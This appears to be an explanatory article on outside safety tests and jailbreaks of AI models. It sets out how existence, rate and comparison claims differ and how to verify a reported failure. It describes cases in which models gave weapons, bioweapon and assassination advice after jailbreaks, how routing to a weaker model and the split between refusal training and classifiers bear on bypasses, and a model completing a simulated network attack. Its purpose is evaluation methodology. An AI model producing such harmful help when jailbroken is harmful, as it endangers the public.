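# Existence proofs and rate estimates in outside tests of AI safety

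## Quick outside tests and the three kinds of claim they make

An outside test of AI safety is an attempt by people who do not work for an AI model's developer to find out whether the model gives harmful help when asked. Most of the models tested are large language models, programs that write text in reply to a typed request, or *prompt*. Developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for weapon instructions or encouragement to self-harm. Outsiders usually begin checking these refusals within hours or weeks of a new model's launch, and publish what they find.

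Security firms, which sell protection against the weaknesses they look for, do much of this testing. According to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*, multiple groups of researchers reported bypassing the safeguards of GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. Campaign groups, reporters, nonprofits and researchers working more or less alone also run tests. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, compared GPT-5 with its predecessor, GPT-4o, and found that GPT-5 gave more dangerous responses, especially on suicide and self-harm, as Landymore reported in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*.

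Cisco, the network-equipment company, ran a typical quick outside test at the end of January 2025. Its researchers, with colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, examined R1, a new model from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful behaviours, and used an automatic attack program to try to get R1 to comply with each. The program obtained a compliant answer to all 50.

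Tests like this stay small for practical reasons. Interest in a launch fades quickly, so testers work fast. Cisco published while R1 was still dominating the headlines. Testers also work cheaply, and Cisco put the cost of its assessment at less than $50. Most have only the access that any customer has, but government testers can get more. OpenAI describes a continuing collaboration with the UK's AI Security Institute, not tied to a single launch, that began in May 2025 to probe the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

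Expertise is also scarce. NBC News reported in *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) that its journalists had obtained hundreds of responses with instructions for explosives, chemical agents and other weapons. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology research fellow at Georgetown University, reviewed 10 of the answers about bioweapons. She found that individual steps often appeared correct but seemed to come from different sources and would be unlikely to work as a complete set.

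Some outside tests are larger. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes one by the nonprofit FAR.AI, which attacked four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what a reliable bypass of each would cost. For two of the models, it found no universal jailbreak (one method that works across a wide range of requests) below an estimated $14,000. Few newsrooms or campaign groups could run a test this large in the week a model launches.

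### Prompts, models and products

A language model writes its answer one piece of text at a time, choosing each piece at random according to probabilities it computes. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal one time and a full answer the next. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At zero, the program picks the most likely piece each time. Cisco used zero so that others could reproduce its results.

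Repeating a request can greatly raise the chance of getting at least one harmful answer. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) put 160 requests that an earlier study had classed as harmful to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta. They made each request 50 times, at a high temperature and without any attack. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers counted as harmful. The earlier study had taken a single answer to each request and reported 31 percent for the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but most of the gap probably comes from the extra tries. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model always refuses, and getting one harmful answer doesn't show that such answers are typical.

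The model is also only part of the product a customer uses. The company may add a *system prompt* (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), filters that scan requests or replies, and *routing*, which passes a request to one of several models. Developers can often use a model with fewer of these additions through a programming interface (API). According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), every app built on a model inherits the model's baseline safety, but additional protections can change the result substantially. In the Centre's audit, Meta's consumer app blocked harmful requests before the model could respond, and ChatGPT's app tested safer than its API.

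Routing can also move users to a model that refuses less often. When NBC News tried its method on GPT-5, the flagship model in ChatGPT, it declined in all 20 tests. But ChatGPT switches to a cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, once a user has sent a certain number of messages (ten in five hours for users who do not pay), and the same method worked on GPT-5-mini 49 percent of the time. A reader who asks whether "ChatGPT" gave dangerous answers needs to know which model replied.

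The set-up matters just as much when the testers choose it themselves. United Nations University's *Findings from SPLX and NeuralTrust testing following the August 2025 GPT-5 release* gives safety scores of 97 percent for GPT-4o and 55 percent for GPT-5, both with prompts "hardened" against attack, so each score describes a model and its prompt together. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, took account of the set-up by testing one model, Kimi K3, in two configurations. In one, the model ran on its developer's own service with a filter active and step-by-step reasoning on, and in the other, an outside company hosted it with no such filter and reasoning off. Because several things changed at once, a difference in results would not show the effect of the filter alone, but it would show how much a verdict on Kimi K3 depends on where the tester accessed it. Many tests don't make this kind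 of comparison. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises current practice for concentrating on models and neglecting the larger systems in which people use them.

A *jailbreak* is an input or method that makes a model give help its safeguards should have stopped. Some tests use one, while others make the request directly. The *judge* is the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a failure, and judges can disagree about the same answer. Cisco used software to detect refusals and had people check the results, so an answer counted as a failure if the model complied. All ten answers Batalis read would probably be failures under that rule, but perhaps none would be if a failure had to contain workable instructions.

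A *sample* is the set of cases the testers tried, used to represent a larger set. Cisco's 50 requests represented the 400 in HarmBench. Another 50 would have given a somewhat different count, so statisticians report a measured rate with a *confidence interval*, the range of true rates compatible with the observed count at a stated level, usually 95 percent. This range is wider when the sample is smaller.

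### Existence, rate and comparison

Published tests make claims of three logical forms. An *existence claim* is a claim that at least one request, put to a stated system under stated conditions, gets an answer the system should not give. One genuine case is enough to make the claim true, however many requests the system properly refuses afterwards.

A *rate claim* has the form "it fails in this share of cases". The percentage has no definite meaning without a denominator, which is a stated set of requests, settings and tries. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), a FAR.AI test of a later Kimi model, reports that the model complied with 0.3 percent of harmful requests when asked directly, and with up to 99.4 percent when the testers used one fixed jailbreak. Both figures can be correct because they are rates under different conditions,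 and neither is *the* failure rate of the model.

A *comparison claim* has the form "A fails more than B", where A and B may be two companies' models or two versions of one model. It ranks two failure rates, so it has the problems of estimating each one, and both rates must measure the same kind of thing.

Some of these claims imply others. If A fails more often than B, then A fails at least sometimes, so a true comparison claim implies an existence claim about A but not about B. So does a true claim that A's failure rate is above zero. Very little follows in the other direction. A single failure shows that the rate is above zero for any set of cases that includes it, but not whether the rate is one in three or one in a million.

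Suppose a reporter writes 30 harmful requests and sends each of them once to two new chatbots, A and B. She reads the replies and counts 9 failures for A and 5 for B. The headline "Chatbot A gives instructions for making poison" would be an existence claim, "Chatbot A fails safety test 30 percent of the time" would be a rate claim, and "Chatbot A less safe than rival" would be a comparison claim. A single article could easily make all three claims from the same 60 replies.

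These claims are not equally well supported. To support the headline about poison, the reporter needs only one authentic reply that contains such instructions. The other 59 replies are irrelevant to that headline.

The 30 percent figure describes the results of her 30 requests exactly, but it is a loose estimate for harmful requests in general. A standard calculation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 17 to 48 percent, and even that interval assumes she drew her requests at random from some larger set, when she made them up.

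The comparison rests on a gap of four requests. If the two chatbots had the same true failure rate, more than a quarter of such tests would still produce a gap at least that large in either direction. The headline also leaves out that B failed five times, which is enough for an existence claim against B.

Suppose a chemist rereads A's nine failures and finds that four are *false positives*, harmless answers that the reporter counted as failures. A's rate falls from 30 to 17 percent, and the difference from B disappears. The claim about poison still holds if the reply it is based on is among the five remaining failures.

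Cisco's post on R1 makes the same three kinds of claim within two sentences. Cisco wrote that the model "failed to block a single harmful prompt", which describes 50 cases and implies an existence claim. It also reported a "100% attack success rate", which is a rate claim, and compared R1 with other leading models, writing that the result contrasted "starkly" with their at least partial resistance. Fortune (2025) repeated all three claims to general readers within days, in the post's words. Cisco drew its requests at random and had people check the results, so its rate is better supported than the invented reporter's. Still, a reader who doubts the ranking of the models, or whether results from 50 requests apply to the other 350, has no reason from those doubts to question that R1 complied with harmful requests.

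Chouldechova and colleagues describe the same shift with an example from medicine. In a trial, 65 percent of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40 percent on the standard one. This is beyond dispute as a description of those patients. The claim that the treatment would do better among patients in general is an inference, which depends on how well the trial's patients represent the others. Calling the treatment "superior" is an evaluation, which also depends on whether three-year survival is the right measure, given side effects and cost. The *estimand* is the quantity in the wider world that a measured number is meant to estimate. "Chatbot A is less safe" requires an estimand, unlike "Chatbot A failed on 9 of 30 requests", but reports of quick tests seldom name one.

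### From finding failures to measuring them

The mixture of claims comes partly from the history of quick tests, most of which are a form of *red teaming*, adversarial testing in which people play the attacker to find weaknesses. The practice is older than language models, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats its use on AI as an outgrowth of its use in computer security. In computer security, red teaming produces a list of holes to close, and people can close them without knowing what share of all possible break-ins would succeed. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) cites a warning that red teaming "is not an audit", and suggests that organisers decide beforehand whether they want to illustrate a few possible vulnerabilities or identify a broad range of them.

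Much AI red teaming still follows an older method. A team tries creative prompts, records the failures and writes a report, according to *Application*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab. The chapter compares this to examining a student by asking whatever questions come to mind. The method is good for finding weaknesses nobody had thought of, but poor for grading a system.

Many readers want scores, though, and red teaming increasingly supplies them. The most common is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful goals that a judge counts as achieved in a test. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) calls it a standard metric across the literature. Automation has contributed to this change. Once one program writes the attacks and another judges the replies, a percentage takes almost no effort to produce, and the work begins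 to resemble a benchmark. In *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note the complaint that red teaming has become "both everything and nothing", but they see a more basic problem in using its numbers to compare systems. They advise that success rates should generally not be compared across time, settings or systems.

Their 2026 paper explains when such comparisons can hold and which kind of test the argument does not cover. Red teaming, they write, often serves as "a type of 'existence proof'" because it produces examples of undesirable behaviour and reveals problems that nobody knew to look for, without trying to quantify them. A quick test that tries each request on an improvised list once may therefore be nearly useless as a measurement but still sound as an existence proof, provided that at least one recorded failure is genuine.

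## What one verified failure establishes

A *verified failure* is a recorded output that someone has confirmed to be authentic, to come from the named system, and to be the kind of failure alleged. A single verified failure proves an existence claim, by an argument with three premises:

1. The output is authentic. The system wrote this text in reply to these messages, and nobody altered or trimmed the record.
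2. The output came from the named system, in the version and set-up stated.
3. The output is the failure alleged.

It follows that the named system can fail in this way under those conditions. Whatever has happened must be possible, so anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject a premise.

The first premise fails if the record is forged, and anyone with a web browser can change the words on a page before taking a screenshot. A genuine record can also mislead if part of it is missing. A user might tell a chatbot to repeat whatever he types next, have it repeat a threat, and crop the screenshot so that only the threat shows. The chatbot did write the threat, but readers will be wrong about what prompted it. A complete transcript, including any standing instructions, removes most of this doubt.

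The second premise often fails by accident. A ChatGPT user who has passed the message limit may think a GPT-5-mini reply came from GPT-5. With *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, a company that hosts a copy may have trained it further or given it other instructions. A harmful answer from an altered copy proves nothing about the original. But open weights also make the premise easier to check, since anyone who doubts a result can download the same file and send it the same prompt.

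The third premise depends on what the tester alleges. "The chatbot answered a question about bioweapons that it should have refused" can be true even if the answer is full of mistakes. "The chatbot gave workable instructions for a bioweapon" is a much stronger allegation, and a reporter can't verify it by reading the reply. The ten answers that Stef Batalis reviewed for NBC News support the first allegation but are evidence against the second. Nobody can responsibly test the second by following the instructions to the end, so expert judgement is usually the best evidence available.

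One verified failure shows that the model failed in that case, but not how many other requests would get a harmful answer. That question arose over Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, the company implied that a US government order rested on a single jailbreak method.

### What the usual criticisms leave untouched

Critics of quick tests often object that the tester used few prompts, picked them by hand, and had no *baseline*, meaning results from another model or an ordinary web search for comparison. These are serious defects in a test that reports a rate or a ranking, but they don't make any of the three premises less likely to be true.

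A tester who sends 3,000 prompts instead of 30 can estimate a failure rate more precisely, but the number of prompts doesn't change whether a transcript is authentic or how harmful its text is.

Hand-picking prompts biases a sample, because the chosen prompts may not resemble the larger set they are meant to represent. For an existence claim, the prompt doesn't have to represent any others, so picking by hand is the sensible way to search. Testers can start with the prompts they think are most likely to cause a failure, and a failure they verify is real however they chose the prompt.

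A baseline would show whether other chatbots fail in the same way. They may well do so, but this one still failed. The lack of a baseline does matter if the allegation itself makes a comparison. A tester who claims that a chatbot gave a novice more help than a search engine would has to show how much help the search engine gives. Otherwise, she has not established the third premise.

Medicine has a similar exception to its usual rules of evidence. Doctors normally treat a report of one patient who fell ill after taking a drug as weak evidence against the drug, because people also fall ill without it. But Jeffrey Aronson and Manfred Hauben argued in a 2006 BMJ paper, *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, that a single case can be conclusive when the injury itself identifies its cause. For example, doctors don't need a control group to conclude that a kidney stone made of a drug came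 from that drug. They may also find deposits of a drug in damaged tissue or trace an infection to a contaminated product.

A verified transcript resembles the kidney stone. Headaches have many causes, but weapon instructions in a chatbot's reply must have come from the chatbot unless someone forged them or another system wrote them, and the first two premises rule out both. The comparison no longer holds when the allegation is about what happened to a user afterwards. If a campaign group says that a chatbot's replies drove someone to self-harm, the transcript proves what the chatbot wrote, but not that it caused the self-harm. People also harm themselves without using chatbots, so the group would need other evidence of a causal link.

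### How far a failure favours "can" over "cannot"

In practice nobody is certain of the premises, so it helps to know how strongly a reported failure should change a reader's mind. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the research arm of the security firm APIsec, gives a formula for this that compares the hypothesis that some method can elicit the harmful output from the model with the hypothesis that no method can.

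A *likelihood ratio* measures how far evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Let *e* be the test procedure's false-positive probability, the chance that it reports a reproduced failure in a model that cannot fail. Kaur takes the chance of such a report for a model that can fail to be 1, so a reproduced failure favours "can" over "cannot" by a factor of 1/*e*.

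If *e* is 1 percent, the factor is 100, so a reader who put the odds at ten to one against the model being able to fail should now put them at ten to one in favour.

Setting the top of the fraction to 1 is generous, because it assumes that the procedure always finds a failure when there is one, and a quick test could easily miss it. If the test would catch the failure in only half of the models that have it, the factor drops from 100 to about 50, which is still strong evidence. Missing failures makes a test less useful, but it only slightly weakens the evidence when the test does find one. The size of *e* matters far more, because it can be anything from almost 0 to almost 1.

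A *null result*, a test that found no failure, provides little evidence on the same question. In Kaur's analysis, its likelihood ratio stays close to 1 however many prompts the testers send, because a model that rarely fails would usually pass too.

The formula applies to whether the model can fail, and a single failure may also be evidence that it fails less often. Take a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public collection. Suppose the two hypotheses are now failure rates of 1 percent and half a percent. We would expect about five failures at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower. If the test finds exactly one, the result favours the lower rate by about seven to one. That failure is strong evidence that the model can fail, but finding only one in 520 prompts is moderate evidence that it fails less often than feared.

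On the narrower of the two questions, whether a model fails once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, a single failure in 520 prompts carries about 1.7 times as much evidence as a test with none. Kaur calls it invalid to compare a null result on that question with the 1/*e* of a failure on the other, which can make the failure look eighteen times as informative.

### False hits in a wide search

The *e* in the formula is the error rate of the whole search that led to the published finding. This rate can be much higher than a judge's error rate on a single output. Suppose an automated judge wrongly marks 1 percent of harmless outputs as failures, and testers run it over 500 harmless outputs. The chance that it gets every one right is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent, so the chance of at least one false hit is about 99.3 percent. If the testers publish whenever the judge finds something, they will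 report a failure in almost every safe model they test. Their *e* is 0.993, and 1/*e* is about 1.007, which is almost no evidence.

Sending more prompts therefore weakens an existence claim if nobody checks the hits. A reporter who sends 30 prompts and reads every reply carefully may have a far smaller *e* than a company that scans 50,000 replies with a program.

False hits are easy to weed out by reading the transcripts. In the example, the judge would produce about five on average, and a person can read five transcripts in an afternoon. Even a second judge no better than the first would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. The chance that at least one harmless output got past both would be about 5 percent, so a hit that passed both would be up to 20 times as likely if the model can produce the failure as if it cannot. A competent human reader should do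 better than the second judge.

Independence matters because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that looks for certain keywords and counts a refusal as a successful attack. Running that judge again on the same reply would give the same wrong verdict, and so would sending the prompt again if the model refused in similar words. Repeating the prompt checks that the output came from the system, which concerns the first two premises, but checking the third requires an independent reading of the output.

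Real judges are probably much worse than the one in the example. Erez and colleagues tested three models with Garak, a popular open-source program that attacks a model automatically and scores its replies. They ran 25 categories of attack and scored the same replies with two judges, Garak's own, which mostly matches words and patterns, and a language model with general instructions. The two judges disagreed on more than 5 percent of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six.

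The researchers then had another language model check the verdicts, and validated its checks against human labels. Against those labels, their method raised the judging accuracy from 72 to 89 percent. These figures don't give the value of *e*, because accuracy counts missed failures as well as false hits. But a judge that is wrong on one reply in nine cannot support an existence claim by itself.

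### What "reproducible" means

Kaur's factor of 1/*e* applies to a *reproduced* failure. A failure is *reproducible* if others can obtain it again by following a stated procedure, even if it takes several tries.

The philosopher Karl Popper wrote in section 8 of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that scientists do not take even their own observations quite seriously until they have repeated them, because only repetition can convince them that they are not dealing with a coincidence. He held that an effect matters to physics if anyone can regularly reproduce it by carrying out the prescribed experiment. If the discoverer can give no instructions for reproducing it, Popper called it an "occult effect", and he thought no serious physicist would publish it as a discovery.

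Popper's reason also applies to tests of AI. Instructions for reproducing a finding let a stranger check it without trusting the person who made it. That trust is hard to give when the finder sells security products or campaigns against the developer. Popper's standard is easy to apply to a prompt that gets a harmful answer every time, but harder to apply in three other cases.

The first is a lone screenshot of a harmful reply, with no prompt and no model name. It is an occult effect in Popper's sense. The event may well have happened, but readers have only the poster's word for the first two premises and cannot test them. If the poster adds the exact prompt, the model's name and the settings, others can try to reproduce the reply. The developer may also be able to find the exchange in its own records and confirm it, which would verify the failure even if nobody could reproduce it. Outsiders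 can rarely count on the developer to do this, so verification usually depends on reproduction.

Suppose a tester sends one prompt 1,000 times and gets a harmful answer once. She can state her procedure exactly, including the number of tries. If the true rate is one in 1,000, another 1,000 tries have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one more harmful answer, and about 3,000 tries have a 95 percent chance. A sceptic who tries 100 times and gets only refusals has not refuted her result, since at that rate this would happen about nine times out of ten.

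A tester who gets one harmful answer in 1,000 tries doesn't know that the true rate is one in 1,000. Her result is compatible, at the 95 percent level, with any rate from about one in 40,000 to about one in 180. At the low end, even 3,000 further tries would usually find nothing. A judge that wrongly marked 1 percent of refusals as failures would also produce about ten false hits in those 1,000 tries, alongside the one real failure. So the tester should read the answer closely, keep the full record, and keep testing until the failure has recurred a few times. Until then, she has an authentic record of one failure and a procedure that may or may not reproduce it.

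In the last case, a failure that many people have seen disappears after the developer changes the model without announcing it. The record still proves that the chatbot gave the answer on 3 August, but it no longer supports the claim that the chatbot gives that answer now. Nobody has refuted that claim, though, because the developer may have fixed the failure only for the published prompt.

It can also be hard to tell whether the system has changed. If a prompt used to work nine times in ten and now fails ten times in a row, the system is almost certainly different. But a prompt that works one time in ten would fail ten times in a row about 35 percent of the time even if nothing had changed. To guard against this, a tester can have someone else reproduce the failure before the developer learns of it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot alter the copies people have already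 downloaded, so others can still check failures in those copies.

Kaur adds that an independent repetition has to start from the beginning, preferably with a different person, and carry nothing over from the first attempt. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, shaping each one by the reply to the last, has run one trial. Ten harmful replies in one long conversation may therefore be a single failure recorded ten times, and they are weaker evidence than one such reply obtained by each of two people working separately.

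### Something happened, can be made to happen, can be done reliably

One verified failure shows that a system can do something in the sense that it is possible, but not in the sense that the system has the ability to do it. In *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975), the philosopher Anthony Kenny described a hopeless darts player who hits the bull's-eye once in his life. The hit shows that hitting it was possible, but not that he has the ability, because he can't do it again when he wants to. Kenny concluded that the logical rule that whatever is actual is possible does not hold for abilities.

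Three claims about a chatbot's failure require different evidence. One verified failure establishes that "it happened", and therefore that "the system can fail in this way", meaning only that such a failure is possible. "It can be made to happen" means that users can cause the failure, so it requires a procedure that reproduces it, and a lucky accident is not enough. "It can be done reliably" is a claim about how often the procedure works, so it requires a count of successes and attempts.

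The difference between the second and third claims shrinks when it is easy to try many times. Kenny's darts player can make only so many throws, but a program can send the same prompt 3,000 times, so an attacker can bring about a failure that occurs once in 1,000 tries more or less at will. The attacker must also be able to recognise success, though. The darts player sees the dart in the bull's-eye, and anyone can tell a refusal from a long answer, but a novice who receives a thousand confident answers about a pathogen, one of them correct, may not know which one it is.

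A test of skill shows how the three claims differ. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that evaluators from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute had Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, attack a simulated corporate network. The network was deliberately vulnerable, and the evaluators gave the model initial access to it. The model completed all 32 steps of the attack in one of ten attempts.

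The one success in ten tries shows that "Kimi K3 can complete this attack" is true, at least in the sense that applies to the darts player. But luck is a poorer explanation for completing a 32-step attack than for hitting the bull's-eye with one throw, because the attack can fail at many points. If the steps were independent and the model had one try at each, it would have to succeed at each step about 93 percent of the time to complete one attack in ten, which suggests real skill at most of the steps. The attack as a whole can't be called reliable, since one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

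In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, FAR.AI tried a fixed jailbreak on a later model. At its best, the jailbreak worked on nearly every request, which is too often to be luck. This supports the third claim for a different kind of task.

### Mindgard and the Kimi models

In July 2026 Mindgard, an AI security testing company, found that it could jailbreak two of Moonshot's models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. The models then gave advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations (*Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits*, bdnews24.com, following the BBC, 2026). Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that a jailbroken Kimi would also volunteer harmful suggestions on other topics, and became "inventive and creative" in doing so.

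Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later, then published a blog post on 12 September. According to Mindgard, Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC had asked Moonshot for comment that month. Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny and was in discussion with Mindgard, and it began an internal review. It told Mindgard by email that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal testing.

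This is an existence claim, and it can be tested by checking its three premises. Mindgard sells AI security testing and gains from striking findings, so readers have some reason to want confirmation that the transcripts are authentic and came from unaltered models. Moonshot's reported replies dispute neither point. That is not an admission, but a developer that could show the transcripts were fake would have a strong motive to do so, and Moonshot had seven weeks to check between the first email and the blog post.

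The third premise holds if the alleged failure is that the models discussed subjects their safeguards should have blocked, since the advice Mindgard obtained is an example. But Ghosh points out in *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* that the researchers did not establish whether the information about weapons or assassinations would work. The evidence therefore does not show that Kimi can teach someone to build a biological weapon.

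Mindgard also alleged that a compromised Kimi K2.6 could let hackers run code on the computers behind it and connect to the internet to launch attacks from there. The press reports present this as something the company believed could happen. The transcripts about weapons do not support this claim, which needs its own evidence, such as a record of code that ran and reached an outside address.

Mindgard reported that the models can give this kind of advice after a jailbreak, which is an existence claim. Moonshot replied with a rate claim, that the models usually decline such requests. Both can be true. In FAR.AI's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro refused almost every direct request, but one fixed jailbreak still worked on it.

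The reply is relevant to some conclusions people might draw from the story. Someone who decided from the headline that Kimi gives bioweapons advice to anybody who asks would learn something from a high refusal rate, if Moonshot said how many requests it had tested and whether any used a jailbreak. "High" could mean 90 percent or 99.9 percent, and a rate for direct requests would be weak evidence of how Kimi responds after a jailbreak.

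To refute Mindgard's finding, Moonshot would have to challenge a premise. It could show that Mindgard had edited the transcripts or tested a copy of the model that someone else had altered, or an expert could show that the supposed weapons advice was harmless. Moonshot could also accept the finding and say that it had since changed its hosted models to block the method. Others could check that claim about the current models by repeating Mindgard's procedure.

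## How broad the failure is, and which developer claims it refutes

Mindgard's finding about Kimi leaves open how many requests the jailbreak works on. People call a model "jailbroken" whether it has given one bad answer or will help with almost anything. Finding the first kind of failure proves much less than finding the second, and can refute fewer of the developer's claims.

### Four degrees of breadth

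Claims that a model can fail differ in how much they assert. From weakest to strongest:

1. One request got a harmful answer once.
2. One request gets a harmful answer dependably, nearly every time anyone sends it.
3. One method gets harmful answers across a subject, so a person who knows it can ask almost anything about, say, breaking into computers.
4. One method gets harmful answers across subjects, so the same person can also ask about explosives and pathogens.

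A verified transcript proves that a request got a harmful answer once, and repeating the request many times shows whether it does so reliably. The tester can establish both without trying any other request.

Claims about a method are harder to establish because they are about how often it works. Suppose a method works on a share *p* of the harmful requests in a subject. One success proves only that *p* is above zero. To claim that the method works across the subject is to claim that *p* is high, perhaps 80 percent or more, which is mostly a prediction about requests the tester has not sent.

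If a tester draws one request at random from a large set about computer attacks and her method works on it, the 95 percent confidence interval for *p* runs from 2.5 to 100 percent, so she has learned very little about how broad the failure is. If the method works on ten requests out of ten, the interval starts at about 69 percent, and with twenty out of twenty, at about 83 percent. FAR.AI's test of one fixed jailbreak on Kimi K3.1 Pro provided evidence of this kind.

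These intervals assume that requests were chosen at random, but people often develop a jailbreak by working on one request until the model complies, then publish that request. The method may work much better on that request than on others. A tester can avoid this problem by setting some requests aside before she starts and trying the finished method on those.

A broad claim implies the weaker ones. If a method succeeds in 80 percent of tries spread evenly over a set of requests, it must succeed at least 80 percent of the time on at least one of them, because an average cannot be higher than the highest value in it. The weaker claims don't imply the broad one, since a method that succeeds every time on one request may never succeed on any other.

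A *narrow* jailbreak, unlike a universal one, works on only a few requests. Nobody has set how wide a range of requests a universal jailbreak must cover, and it is not always clear what counts as one method. A tester who has to rework her prompt for every new request has a collection of narrow jailbreaks and skill at adapting them. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it defined a universal jailbreak as a prompt, script or surrounding program that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. It contrasted this with jailbreaks that take extra effort to adapt to each new situation.

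Three days later, Anthropic used a looser definition. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* defines a universal jailbreak as a method that very broadly bypasses the safeguards and unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. A method that opened up all of cybersecurity but nothing in biology would meet this definition, but arguably not the one in the launch post. Anyone who claims that a universal jailbreak exists, or that none does, should therefore specify the subject and the share of requests they mean.

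### What it takes to refute a developer's claim

One verified failure refutes a claim only if the claim rules out every failure. Most safety claims by developers don't.

| Developer's claim | What it asserts | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| "The model never gives this help" or "jailbreak-proof" | No request gets the help, by any method | One verified failure |
| "Our safeguards greatly reduce misuse" | Misuse is much rarer with the safeguards than without them | Similar rates of misuse with and without the safeguards |
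| "Our safeguards block most attempts" | Fewer than half of a stated set of attempts succeed | A count in which half or more succeed |
| "Better protected than the last model" | The new model fails less often than the old one | A test of both under the same conditions in which the new one fails as often or more |
| "No tester has found a universal jailbreak" | Searches up to a certain date found none | Proof that a tester had found one by that date. A universal jailbreak found later puts the claim out of date |

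A claim that a safeguard blocks most attempts allows for some failures. If the safeguard stops 99 percent of 10,000 attempts, about 100 will get through, and any of those would give someone a genuine screenshot of a failure.

Failures can refute a claimed success rate if the tester also counts her attempts. If a safeguard stops 99 percent of independent attempts, the chance of getting past it five times in five tries is about one in ten billion. But five screenshots of successful attempts, taken from an unknown number of tries, are compatible with the same safeguard.

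No number of narrow jailbreaks refutes the claim that nobody has found a universal one. But having many of them does make the claim less reassuring, since an attacker with fifty narrow methods may be able to do most of what he wants.

A failure may also leave a safety claim unrefuted only because the claim is vague. A claim to "greatly" reduce misuse, for example, gives no figure, so almost any reduction is compatible with it.

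### Claude Fable 5 and its launch claims

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

Fable 5 had stronger safeguards so that the public could use it. The main ones were *classifiers*, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests and replies. When a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered instead, and the user was told.

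In its launch post, Anthropic made several claims about how well the safeguards worked against cyberattacks. The closest to a claim that the safeguards never fail was its report that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tests. According to a footnote, nobody tried to evade the safeguards in those tests, so a jailbreak would not contradict the result.

Anthropic also described an outside partner's test in which Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful requests sent as single messages, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. A new jailbreak would not refute this result either. Someone could refute it by finding a harmful answer in the transcripts that the partner had missed.

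Anthropic also reported that Fable 5 resisted an automatic attacker better than the models it had previously made generally available. In this internal test, the attacker had 400 turns to get the model to complete a short hacking task, and could start again or go back whenever the safeguards stopped it. Anthropic added that the tasks were mostly simple and that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic ones, which suggests that the attacker sometimes succeeded on the simple tasks.

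Anthropic reported that participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find, spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Outside red teams had not found one on long tasks either, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. The company thought it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and said it aimed to make them slow and costly.

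The Institute's partial success should count alongside the 1,000 hours. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but specialists who get part of the way to one in a short time may well succeed with more time.

### The claim by "Pliny the Liberator"

Shortly after the launch, a person known online as Pliny the Liberator, who has a reputation for jailbreaks, announced that they had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. They also published several screenshots and what was supposedly the model's system prompt.

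An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. After examining the examples, the company concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also reviewed recent use of the model and reported no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content.

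Anthropic disputed two premises of the existence claim: that the outputs came from Fable 5, and that they showed the alleged failure. The first objection is plausible because Opus 4.8 answers instead whenever a classifier intervenes, and a user who missed the notice could easily attribute its answer to Fable 5. SecurityWeek does not report which system Anthropic thought had written the outputs.

The spokesperson conceded that Pliny's approach could keep the model answering after it had refused, and called this a known weakness of nearly all large language models. Anthropic argued that the classifiers work separately from the model, so getting past its refusals does not switch them off. But the company also trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, and its later post on the episode lists this training among the model's defences. Pliny may therefore have defeated the refusal training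 but not the classifiers, which are the more important protection.

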